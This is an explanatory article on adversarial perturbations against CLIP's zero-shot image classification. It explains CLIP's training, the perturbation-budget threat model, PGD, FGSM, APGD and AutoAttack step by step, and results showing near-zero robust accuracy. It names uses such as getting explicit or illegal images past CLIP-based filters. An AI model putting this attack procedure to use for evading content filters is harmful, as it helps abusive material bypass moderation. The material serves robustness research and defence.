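# Adversarial perturbations against CLIP zero-shot image classification

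## What does CLIP do, and what counts as an attack on it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It scores how well text matches an image. People use it to classify images, search image collections with written queries and filter training data for other models. Many systems that answer questions about pictures also use its image-processing half. An adversarial perturbation against CLIP is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make CLIP misclassify the image. People usually don't notice the change.

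By 2014, before CLIP existed, researchers knew that many image classifiers fail on pictures that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly, and that classifiers with different designs often fail on the same altered picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tried to explain these failures. Those classifiers learned a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, whereas CLIP's classes come from text that the user writes. An account of attacks on CLIP therefore has to start with how it relates text to images.

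### Training on images and captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a text into an embedding with the same number of entries (512 in the smaller versions of CLIP, 768 in a larger one). CLIP compares the two embeddings using cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a better match.

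*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying texts. Nobody labelled the images by class. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computed the cosine of every image with every text, about a billion cosines in all. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the cosines of the 32,768 true pairs relative to the others.

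The function that measures how far the encoders are from this goal is the contrastive loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it out. For a batch of N pairs, with xᵢ and yᵢ the length-one embeddings of the i-th image and its text, and s a positive factor that CLIP also learns, it is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(s xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

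The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i from all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for text i. The loss falls as both rise. It treats every text from another pair as a wrong answer, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. For example, two dog photos in one batch may have captions that fit either photo.

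Adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch doesn't change the loss. A true pair's cosine therefore doesn't have to be high, as long as it is higher than those of mismatched pairs with the same image or caption. In practice, the difference is small.

### From captions to classes

Suppose someone wants to sort photos into dogs, cats and planes. They write one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and pass these class prompts through the text encoder. For a new photo they compute the image embedding and choose the class whose prompt has the highest cosine with it. This is zero-shot classification: "zero-shot" because CLIP has seen no labelled examples of the task. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, state the rule for an image x and prompts t₁ to t_K, with φ for the image encoder and ψ for the text encoder:

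predicted class = argmax over k of cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Once the prompts are chosen, the text encoder only needs to run once. It produces K fixed vectors, one per class, which act as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder. An attacker can therefore use the standard methods for attacking image classifiers. Many evaluations use several prompts per class instead of one. For example, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, average the embeddings of all the prompts for a class and rescale the average to length one. This still gives one vector per class, so the classification rule is the same.

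CLIP's answer depends on which classes are on the list, and it can be wrong without an attacker. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) tested one version of CLIP on the insect photos from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. It got 81.2% of them right when it had only the five insect classes to choose from, but 57.0% when the other 95 classes were added. The photos and their cosines with the insect prompts were the same, but some of the new prompts scored higher.

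### Dog or cat: a worked example

The rule above gives a class but no probability. To get one, CLIP multiplies each cosine by the factor s from the training loss, known as the logit scale. OpenAI capped it at 100 during training, and 100 is the value that *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses in its formula for CLIP. Other papers divide by a "temperature" of 0.01, which is the same operation. The scaled cosines are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

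probability of class k = exp(100 cosₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 cosⱼ)

A photo of a dog might have a cosine of 0.27 with the prompt "a photo of a dog" and 0.23 with "a photo of a cat". The logits are then 27 and 23, and "dog" gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. Swapping the two cosines changes each by only 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, but makes CLIP equally confident in the wrong class, with 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The predicted class changes to "cat" once each cosine has moved by slightly more than 0.02.

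The logit scale turns a small difference between cosines into a large difference between probabilities. Without it, the same two cosines would give "dog" a probability of 0.51. The scale doesn't change which class wins, because multiplying every cosine by the same positive number preserves their order. Adding classes with lower cosines doesn't change the winner either, but it does lower the winner's probability. If 998 more classes each had a cosine of 0.20, "dog" would still come first, with a probability of about 0.52.

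These cosines are realistically low and close together. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space (the modality gap), so even a perfect caption's cosine with its image is far below 1. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors that appear as the list of classes grows to a small margin between right and wrong class prompts. People who use CLIP to check whether captions fit their images set thresholds in the same range as the example. To build LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, its creators dropped every pair with a cosine below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples (*LAION-400M*, 2021). *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, lists a threshold of 0.28 for a later LAION collection and, for another collection called DataComp, 0.281 or 0.243 depending on which version of CLIP did the scoring.

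### What the attacker may change

The definition of an attack must limit how much the image can change, because replacing the dog photo with a cat photo would prove nothing about CLIP. The usual limit is a budget, written ε, on the change to each colour value of each pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue values of every pixel as integers from 0 to 255, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255 of the full range. Under a budget of 2/255, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122.

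The budget limits how far each colour value can move, but the attacker may change all of them, each in its own direction. CLIP's standard input is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 colour values. The budget ε is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value. An adversarial image z for an original x with true class y must satisfy ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, be a valid image, and make the argmax rule return something other than y.

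Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this limit does not match real attackers very well. Someone who wants to get a picture past a filter has no reason to stop at two steps per colour value. They defend the limit because it is exact, so different groups can test the same claim, and because a change this small should not alter what the picture shows. They also argue that a model which fails under a tight limit will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. However, a model that withstands changes of up to 2/255 may still misclassify a picture that has been rotated or had a sticker added.

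### Goals, access and accuracy

An untargeted attack succeeds if CLIP assigns the image any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if CLIP assigns it the class the attacker chose in advance. If the only classes are "dog" and "cat", the two are the same. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack on the dog photo can succeed with any of 999 classes, and a targeted attack with only one.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each colour value. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most send images to the system and see its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines "white-box" more strictly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, requiring knowledge of the training data as well. Nobody outside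 OpenAI could meet that condition for the original CLIP, because its training set is private. Research on CLIP uses the looser definition. For example, *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) gives the white-box attacker the model, its gradients and the true label of the image.

White-box access is often a realistic assumption for CLIP, because OpenAI published the weights. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two systems that answer questions about images, both contain OpenAI's image encoder with its weights unchanged, so an attacker can download that component. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally for assuming a well-informed attacker, citing the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on its design staying secret.

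Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. If a model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and 140 of those remain correct under attack, its clean accuracy is 70% and its robust accuracy is 14%. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, often defined as the share of initially correct images that the attack causes the model to misclassify, which here is 560 of 700, or 80%. Checking every permitted change to an image is not feasible, so a weak attack can miss perturbations that would cause errors and make the model look more robust than it is. This hardly matters for the original CLIP, since standard attacks already reduce its robust accuracy to close to zero.

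By causing a misclassification, an attacker might get explicit pictures past a filter or advertisements past an ad-blocker, as Carlini and colleagues mention. The makers of LAION-400M used CLIP embeddings to screen out illegal content, which gives anyone uploading such content a direct motive to fool CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that when a chatbot uses CLIP's encoder, manipulated images on the web could be used to defraud users or spread false information.

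### The models and their sizes

This research often uses three families of CLIP-style models. The first is OpenAI's own. The second is OpenCLIP, an open reproduction that uses the same network designs and nearly the same training recipe, but trains on the public LAION collections of up to two billion image-text pairs. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the training data from that of the design.

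The third is Google's SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced. It replaces the contrastive loss with one that treats each image-text pair separately, as either matching or not. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns a scale, but it also learns a constant that it adds to every score. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that users typically classify images with SigLIP by applying the same softmax over classes as with CLIP. The constant is the same for every class and cancels out, so SigLIP still predicts the class with the highest cosine, and swapping the cosines for "dog" and "cat" would fool it too.

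Names such as ViT-B/32 describe the image encoder. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. The letter gives the network's size (B for base, L for large), and the number gives the patch's side length in pixels. The table uses figures for OpenCLIP from Cherti and colleagues. Accuracy is zero-shot, measured on unperturbed images from ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes.

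| Image encoder | Patches per 224-pixel image | Embedding length | Parameters, both encoders | OpenCLIP clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 512 | 151 million | 66.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 512 | 150 million | 70.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 768 | 428 million | 75.2% |

B/16 has almost the same number of parameters as B/32, but it cuts the image into four times as many pieces and needs nearly three times the computation. Of these models, only L/14 has substantially more parameters.

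On unmodified images, the newer model families are more accurate than CLIP at the same size. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the ImageNet accuracy of B/16 models as 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2. The largest SigLIP 2 model, whose image encoder has about a billion parameters, reaches 85.0%.

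## How is an adversarial image computed?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to lower a loss. An attack on CLIP uses the same mathematics but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker chooses a loss that is high when CLIP misclassifies the image, calculates how changing each colour value would affect the loss, and shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises it.

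### One step, on the dog photo

An attacker with white-box access works through this loop:

1. Run the class prompts through the text encoder once and store the resulting vectors.
2. Run the image through the image encoder, compute its cosine with each stored vector, and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which consists of one slope for each of the 150,528 colour values. A single pass backwards through the image encoder gives all of them.
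4. Move each colour value up by a fixed step α if its slope is positive, and down by α if its slope is negative.
5. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid range from 0 to 255.
6. Go back to step 2 with the altered image.

Steps 2 to 5 fit into one formula, where xᵗ is the image after t rounds, Π is the clipping, and sign turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0:

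xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularized for testing image classifiers. "Projected" refers to the clipping. The method increases the loss, which is the same as doing gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that CLIP gives to the true class y. Take the dog photo again, with a cosine of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.23 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is 0.98 and the loss is about 0.02. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of this loss for any classifier that uses a softmax. With CLIP's logits, which are 100 times the cosines, and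 only two classes, it becomes

∇L = 100 · p_cat · (∇cos_cat − ∇cos_dog)

Each colour value therefore moves in whichever direction favours "cat" over "dog". The factor in front, about 1.8 here, is the same for every colour value, and the sign function removes it.

Suppose the slopes of cos_cat − cos_dog have an average size of 0.00005, a figure chosen for illustration. Moving one colour value by 1/255 of its range then changes the difference by 0.0000002 on average. Moving all 150,528 colour values, each in the direction that favours "cat", changes it by 0.03. The lead of "dog" falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.74. If the slopes stay the same, a second step puts "cat" ahead by 0.02, with a probability of 0.87. Every colour value has then moved by 2/255, so with a budget of 2/255, a third step in the same direction would have no effect.

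The sign function moves a colour value with a tiny slope just as far as one with a steep slope. Goodfellow and colleagues showed why this is the right choice when the limit applies to each colour value separately. Moving one value the full distance doesn't reduce how far the others can move. As long as the slopes hold steady, the loss rises fastest when every value moves the full distance in its uphill direction.

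Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because about half of them work against the attack and the effects cancel out. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise of up to 4/255 to the clean images of 16 test sets, and CLIP's average accuracy went from 61.5% to 61.6%. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255 brought it down to 2.7%.

### From one step to many

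The oldest attack of this family takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

z = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the full allowed change in one step, using the gradient at the original image. This is the best possible attack on a simple linear classifier, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a long step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recalculates the gradient each time, which requires one forward and one backward pass per step.

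With steps of 1/255, a colour value takes four steps to reach the edge of a 4/255 budget, and further steps let the attack correct earlier moves. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on small networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, and found that the loss rose steadily and then levelled off after a small number of steps. Studies of CLIP use between 2 and 100 steps. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses 2 or 10 to generate attacked images for training, where the attack must be rerun for every batch, and 100 for evaluation. Su and Balogh use 10 steps at a budget of 4/255, which is enough to reduce CLIP's average accuracy on six test sets to 0.03%.

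Harder goals need more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the chatbot LLaVA output an exact sentence of their choosing by attacking it through its CLIP encoder. They ran 10,000 steps per image and found the attack much less successful with 500.

Many versions of PGD begin at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were nearly the same. A photo therefore has many about equally effective adversarial versions, and a single run usually finds one of them. The team conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Later work found exceptions, which come from the choice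 of loss and step size.

### Four objectives

The loop works with any loss that has a gradient. Most attacks on CLIP use one of four losses, which differ in what the attacker has to know.

| Objective | What the attack does | Class prompts needed | Label needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | Raises −log p_y for the true class y | All | True class |
| Cross-entropy, targeted | Lowers −log p_t for a chosen class t | All | Chosen class |
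| Margin (CW, DLR) | Raises the best wrong class relative to the true one | All | True class |
| Label-free | Moves the image embedding away from where it started | None | None |

The attack in the dog example moves the image **away from the true class**. This requires the true label, which an attacker can get by looking at the photo. With more than two classes, following the gradient lowers the image's cosine similarity with the true class and raises its similarity with each other class in proportion to that class's current probability.

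*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), two papers on defending CLIP, include simpler attacks that only lower the cosine between the image and the prompt for its true class. This requires one prompt instead of the full list, but it doesn't account for the other classes. If the cosines for "dog" and "cat" both fall by 0.05, CLIP still classifies the image as "dog".

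To push an image toward a chosen class, the attacker replaces the true class with the target and goes down the gradient instead of up, so the plus sign in the PGD formula becomes a minus. Stanislav Fort used this objective in January 2021, a week after OpenAI released CLIP, and published the results in a blog post, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*.

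Fort took the test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "airplane", "frog" and "truck", and used the bare class names as prompts. CLIP classified 87.37% of the unmodified images correctly. Fort then picked a target class and repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of the cross-entropy for that class, using an arbitrary learning rate of 0.1 that needed no tuning. CLIP typically gave the target class a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and the altered images still looked much like the originals. The same method is used against ordinary classifiers, so CLIP's unusual training had not made it harder to attack. The altered images also fooled CLIP with some rewordings of the class names.

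The post shows that the attack works but doesn't measure how robust CLIP is. Fort didn't fix a perturbation budget or report a success rate over the whole test set, so the result isn't directly comparable with accuracy at 1/255 or 2/255.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class. Getting a dog image classified as a cat may take a smaller perturbation than getting it classified as a plane. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

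**Past the best rival.** Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the choice can make a large difference. The one now known as the CW loss works directly on the logits z:

CW = max over k ≠ y of z_k − z_y

The CW loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. It is negative while the model is right and positive once the attack succeeds, so an untargeted attacker tries to raise it. Cross-entropy can push up many wrong classes at once. If the dog photo were compared with 998 more classes, each with a cosine of 0.20, each would have a much lower probability than "cat", but their combined probability would be about 50 times as high. Most of the upward push would then go to classes that are further from winning, whereas the CW loss would push up only "cat".

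**Away from the starting point.** The label-free objective doesn't involve classes at all. It increases the distance between the embedding of the altered image and that of the original:

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The two 2026 papers instead lower the cosine between the two embeddings. For embeddings of length one, this is equivalent to increasing the distance, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos. Without that scaling, an attack can increase the distance by making the embedding longer without changing its direction, which has no effect on zero-shot classification.

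PGD needs a random start for this objective. At the original image the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero and PGD would not change the image. Adding a little noise first makes the gradient nonzero.

### When the label-free attack falls short

Su and Balogh tested three of these objectives on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, each with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent. The clean figures come from their main experiment, and they ran the attacks on samples of up to 4,000 images per test set.

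| Test set | Classes | Clean | Away from true class | Toward chosen class | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 96.4 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 25.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 85.1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 17.48 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 40.6 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 8.03 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 57.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 5.55 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 102 | 65.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
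| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 100 | 20.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

On average, the label-free attack left 10% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.03% for the untargeted cross-entropy attack. The gap was largest on the two test sets with ten classes. On STL-10, about a quarter of the images that CLIP originally got right were still classified correctly after the label-free attack, compared with only about 3% on FGVC Aircraft.

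This may be because changing the class requires moving the embedding toward a rival prompt relative to the true one. The label-free attack maximizes how far the embedding moves, which may not take it toward any rival. For example, it might lower the dog photo's cosines with the true and rival prompts from 0.27 and 0.23 to 0.10 and 0.08, and CLIP would still classify it as "dog". With a hundred similar classes, such as aircraft models, the embedding is likely to end up close to some rival. The number of classes may not be the whole explanation, because the test sets also differ in how similar their classes are.

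Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality for their defence which implies that, when all embeddings have length one, no prompt's cosine with the image can change by more than the distance the image embedding moves. An attack that barely moves the embedding therefore can't change the class unless the original margin was tiny. But the dog photo needs a change of only about 0.02 in each cosine, and an attacker who knows the classes can aim for that change directly.

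An attacker who knows the list of classes should therefore use it. The label-free attack is useful when the list is unknown or doesn't exist, as when a chatbot takes CLIP's embeddings directly as input. A single image altered this way may also cause errors in several systems at once.

An untargeted attack can stop as soon as the predicted class changes. Su and Balogh also tested this early stopping, and undefended CLIP's accuracy stayed at 0.03%, because any wrong class counts as an error. But the embedding moves less when the attack stops early, which matters for defences that try to detect or reverse the movement.

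### How the logit scale changes the attack

The logit scale doesn't affect the predicted class, but it can change how well an attack works. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the computer rounds the probability of the true class to exactly 1 and the others to 0, the gradient is zero and PGD stops changing the image, so the model looks robust only because the attack failed.

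Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. They ran 100 steps of PGD, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. It found many more adversarial images when the logits were divided. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar failure in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attack's success rate dropped to 88.6% on one network and 93.4% on another when the loss was computed from probabilities instead of logits. The images on which it failed had a cross-entropy of exactly zero.

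CLIP should rarely have this problem, despite its scale of 100, because its cosines are so close together. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to 1 when the leading class is ahead by about 17 logits. For CLIP, that is a cosine lead of 0.17, about four times the lead in the dog example. In 16-bit arithmetic, which people often use to save time and memory, a lead of 0.08 is enough. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked chatbots first in 16-bit arithmetic, then repeated the attack in 32-bit on the images where the first attack had failed. They say the 32-bit attack is stronger but takes more computation.

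Results on CLIP suggest that vanishing gradients are not protecting it. If they were, a loss based on logits should break more images than cross-entropy does, but Xing and colleagues found the opposite at a perturbation limit of 1/255. On ImageNet, CLIP kept 1.15% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 1.46% under the CW attack, which uses a logit-based loss. On Caltech101, a set of object photos, it kept 14.7% and 20.9%, respectively.

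A scale that is too low instead spreads the attack more evenly across the wrong classes. Suppose the dog photo has a third class, "plane", with a cosine of 0.20. At a scale of 100, "cat" is 20 times as probable as "plane", so the cross-entropy attack concentrates on "cat". At a scale of 1, the two are almost equally probable, and the attack pushes toward both about equally. With only two classes, the scale doesn't change the direction of a step, apart from rounding. Published formulas don't always include the scale (Xing and colleagues write theirs without it), so anyone repeating an experiment has to check the code.

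Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale at all. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the three classes above, the logits are 27, 23 and 20, so the DLR is −4/7, or −0.57. The raw cosines give the same value, −0.04/0.07. The formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work when the only classes are "dog" and "cat".

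### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD's other weakness is its fixed step size. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, for example, uses 100 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 1/255. If the attack begins at the original image, each colour value can only be unchanged, 1/255 higher or 1/255 lower. More steps can switch it between these three values but can't reach values in between. For reasons like this, Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

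Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds some momentum, so that each move partly continues the previous one. It checks progress at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

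Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models, most of them trained to resist attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 5.5 points, while changing the stepping rule lowered it by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

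- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Square Attack is included to find errors in models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Croce and Hein ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers that had proposed defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend the set as a minimum test for new defences, and don't claim that it finds every adversarial image.

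Studies of CLIP often run only part of AutoAttack. Schlarmann and colleagues use its two APGD attacks with 100 steps each. One of these uses the targeted DLR loss, which they describe as stronger than the untargeted one. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* also uses two APGD attacks, but lists the second only as APGD-DLR and calls the pair AutoAttack. Robust accuracies reported under the name AutoAttack may therefore come from attacks of different strength.

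## How much accuracy survives a change of one or two 255ths?

CLIP as OpenAI released it, with no defence, keeps almost no accuracy when an attacker who has its weights changes each colour value by at most one or two 255ths. A limit of 1/255 is enough to lower the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32 from about 60% to about 1%, and a stronger attack within the same limit lowers it to zero. At 2/255, the accuracy of the larger ViT-L/14 falls from 75% to zero.

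### Results at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of CLIP's robustness to such attacks. It examined how to make CLIP robust on tasks it wasn't trained on, using ImageNet and 15 other test sets. Several later studies used a similar setup.

In the study by Xing and colleagues, a ten-step PGD attack reduced CLIP's average accuracy to 2.7% at 1/255 and 0.09% at 4/255. The paper doesn't name the image encoder, but it is almost certainly ViT-B/32, because the clean accuracies match those that Su and Balogh report for that encoder on all six test sets the two studies share.

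Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger attack, the two APGD runs from AutoAttack. The table shows undefended CLIP's accuracy in percent. A dash means the study has no result for that budget.

| Study and encoder | Test images | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, B/32 | ImageNet | 59.7 | 1.2 | – | 0.0 |
| Xing and colleagues, B/32 | Average of 16 sets | 61.5 | 2.7 | – | 0.1 |
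| Schlarmann and colleagues, B/32 | ImageNet | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, B/32 | Average of 13 other sets | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, L/14 | ImageNet | 74.9 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, L/14 | Average of 13 other sets | 73.1 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of their 14 test sets. With a budget of 2/255, L/14 classified only one of the 14,000 attacked images correctly, a picture from a collection of sketches. If the images are a random sample, the model's true accuracy under this attack on each of the other 13 sets is very likely below 0.3%, though not necessarily zero.

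In the study by Xing and colleagues, the accuracy CLIP kept after ten steps of PGD at 1/255 varied by test set. It kept 14.7% on Caltech101 and 11.0% on STL-10, which both show everyday objects, but 0.7% on Food101, a set of dishes, and 1.0% on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since it was between 84% and 88% on Caltech101, Food101 and Oxford Pets. The classes in Food101 and Oxford Pets look more alike than everyday objects do, which may leave smaller margins between their prompts and explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because CIFAR-10 has ten very different classes and also fell to 0.7%. At 4/255 the differences nearly vanish, and even Caltech101 falls to 0.6%.

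An attacked model can do much worse than guessing. On PCAM, a two-class set of microscope images of lymph tissue, CLIP got 52.0% of the unmodified images right, about the same as chance. Under attack at 1/255 it got 0.08% right, because the attack turned almost every correct answer into a wrong one.

### Comparison with ordinary image classifiers

Ordinary classifiers also fail under small perturbations, so these results don't show whether CLIP is unusually fragile. Wang, Jia and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), using a benchmark called RoZ. They compared CLIP with classifiers that have the same network designs but learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from labelled photos. They ran the same attacks on both kinds of model, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images.

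One of these attacks, DeepFool, looks for a small perturbation instead of using a fixed budget. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, moves the image towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the class changes. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds and recorded the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1/255 is about 0.0039. For ViT-B/32, the median was 0.0008 with CLIP and 0.0049 with the ordinary classifier.

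The next table converts the DeepFool medians to 255ths. It also shows accuracy at a fixed budget of 8/255 under a single FGSM step and under the basic iterative method (BIM), which here takes 12 smaller FGSM steps. OpenAI released versions of CLIP with ResNets and with vision transformers, a newer network design.

| Image encoder | Median change, ordinary | Median change, CLIP | FGSM accuracy, ordinary | FGSM accuracy, CLIP | BIM accuracy, ordinary | BIM accuracy, CLIP |
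|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.51/255 | 0.05/255 | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | 0.56/255 | 0.08/255 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1.25/255 | 0.20/255 | 22.0% | 10.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.02/255 | 0.23/255 | 16.1% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0% |

At 8/255, the many-step attack defeats both CLIP and ordinary classifiers, so this budget is too large to tell them apart. But the median perturbation DeepFool needs to change a model's answer is four to ten times as large for an ordinary classifier as for CLIP.

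The exact ratio is uncertain. DeepFool doesn't always find the smallest perturbation, so its medians are upper limits. When Wang and colleagues used BIM to search for small perturbations, the medians for B/32 were 0.001 and 0.004, a ratio of about four instead of six.

The medians also cover all images. CLIP's B/32 misclassifies 37% of ImageNet photos without any attack, compared with 21% for the ordinary classifier. If those photos count as needing a perturbation of zero, CLIP's median is lower partly because CLIP makes more mistakes on unaltered photos.

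Even so, the difference matters at small budgets. BIM's median of 0.004 is about 1/255, so the ordinary B/32 would probably still classify roughly 40% to 50% of images correctly at that budget. CLIP's B/32 classifies about 1% correctly.

### Perturbations smaller than one step of an image file

CLIP's median of 0.0008 is a fifth of 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record. If the attack moves a colour value from 120 to 120.2, saving the image rounds it back to 120. If no value moves by half a step or more, the saved image is identical to the original.

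The ordinary B/32's median change of 1.25 steps would partly survive in the saved file. A value that moved from 120 to 121.25 would become 121, keeping four fifths of the change.

The figure of 0.0008 therefore shows how close a typical photo is to a wrong answer, but an attacker can't save a perturbation that small in an 8-bit file. Researchers can still measure it because a program can pass fractional colour values directly to the model.

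Rounding pixel values to whole numbers doesn't protect CLIP. When PGD starts from an 8-bit image and uses a step size of 1/255, the pixel values it produces are already whole numbers on the 0–255 scale, so rounding changes nothing. A budget of 1/255 is enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

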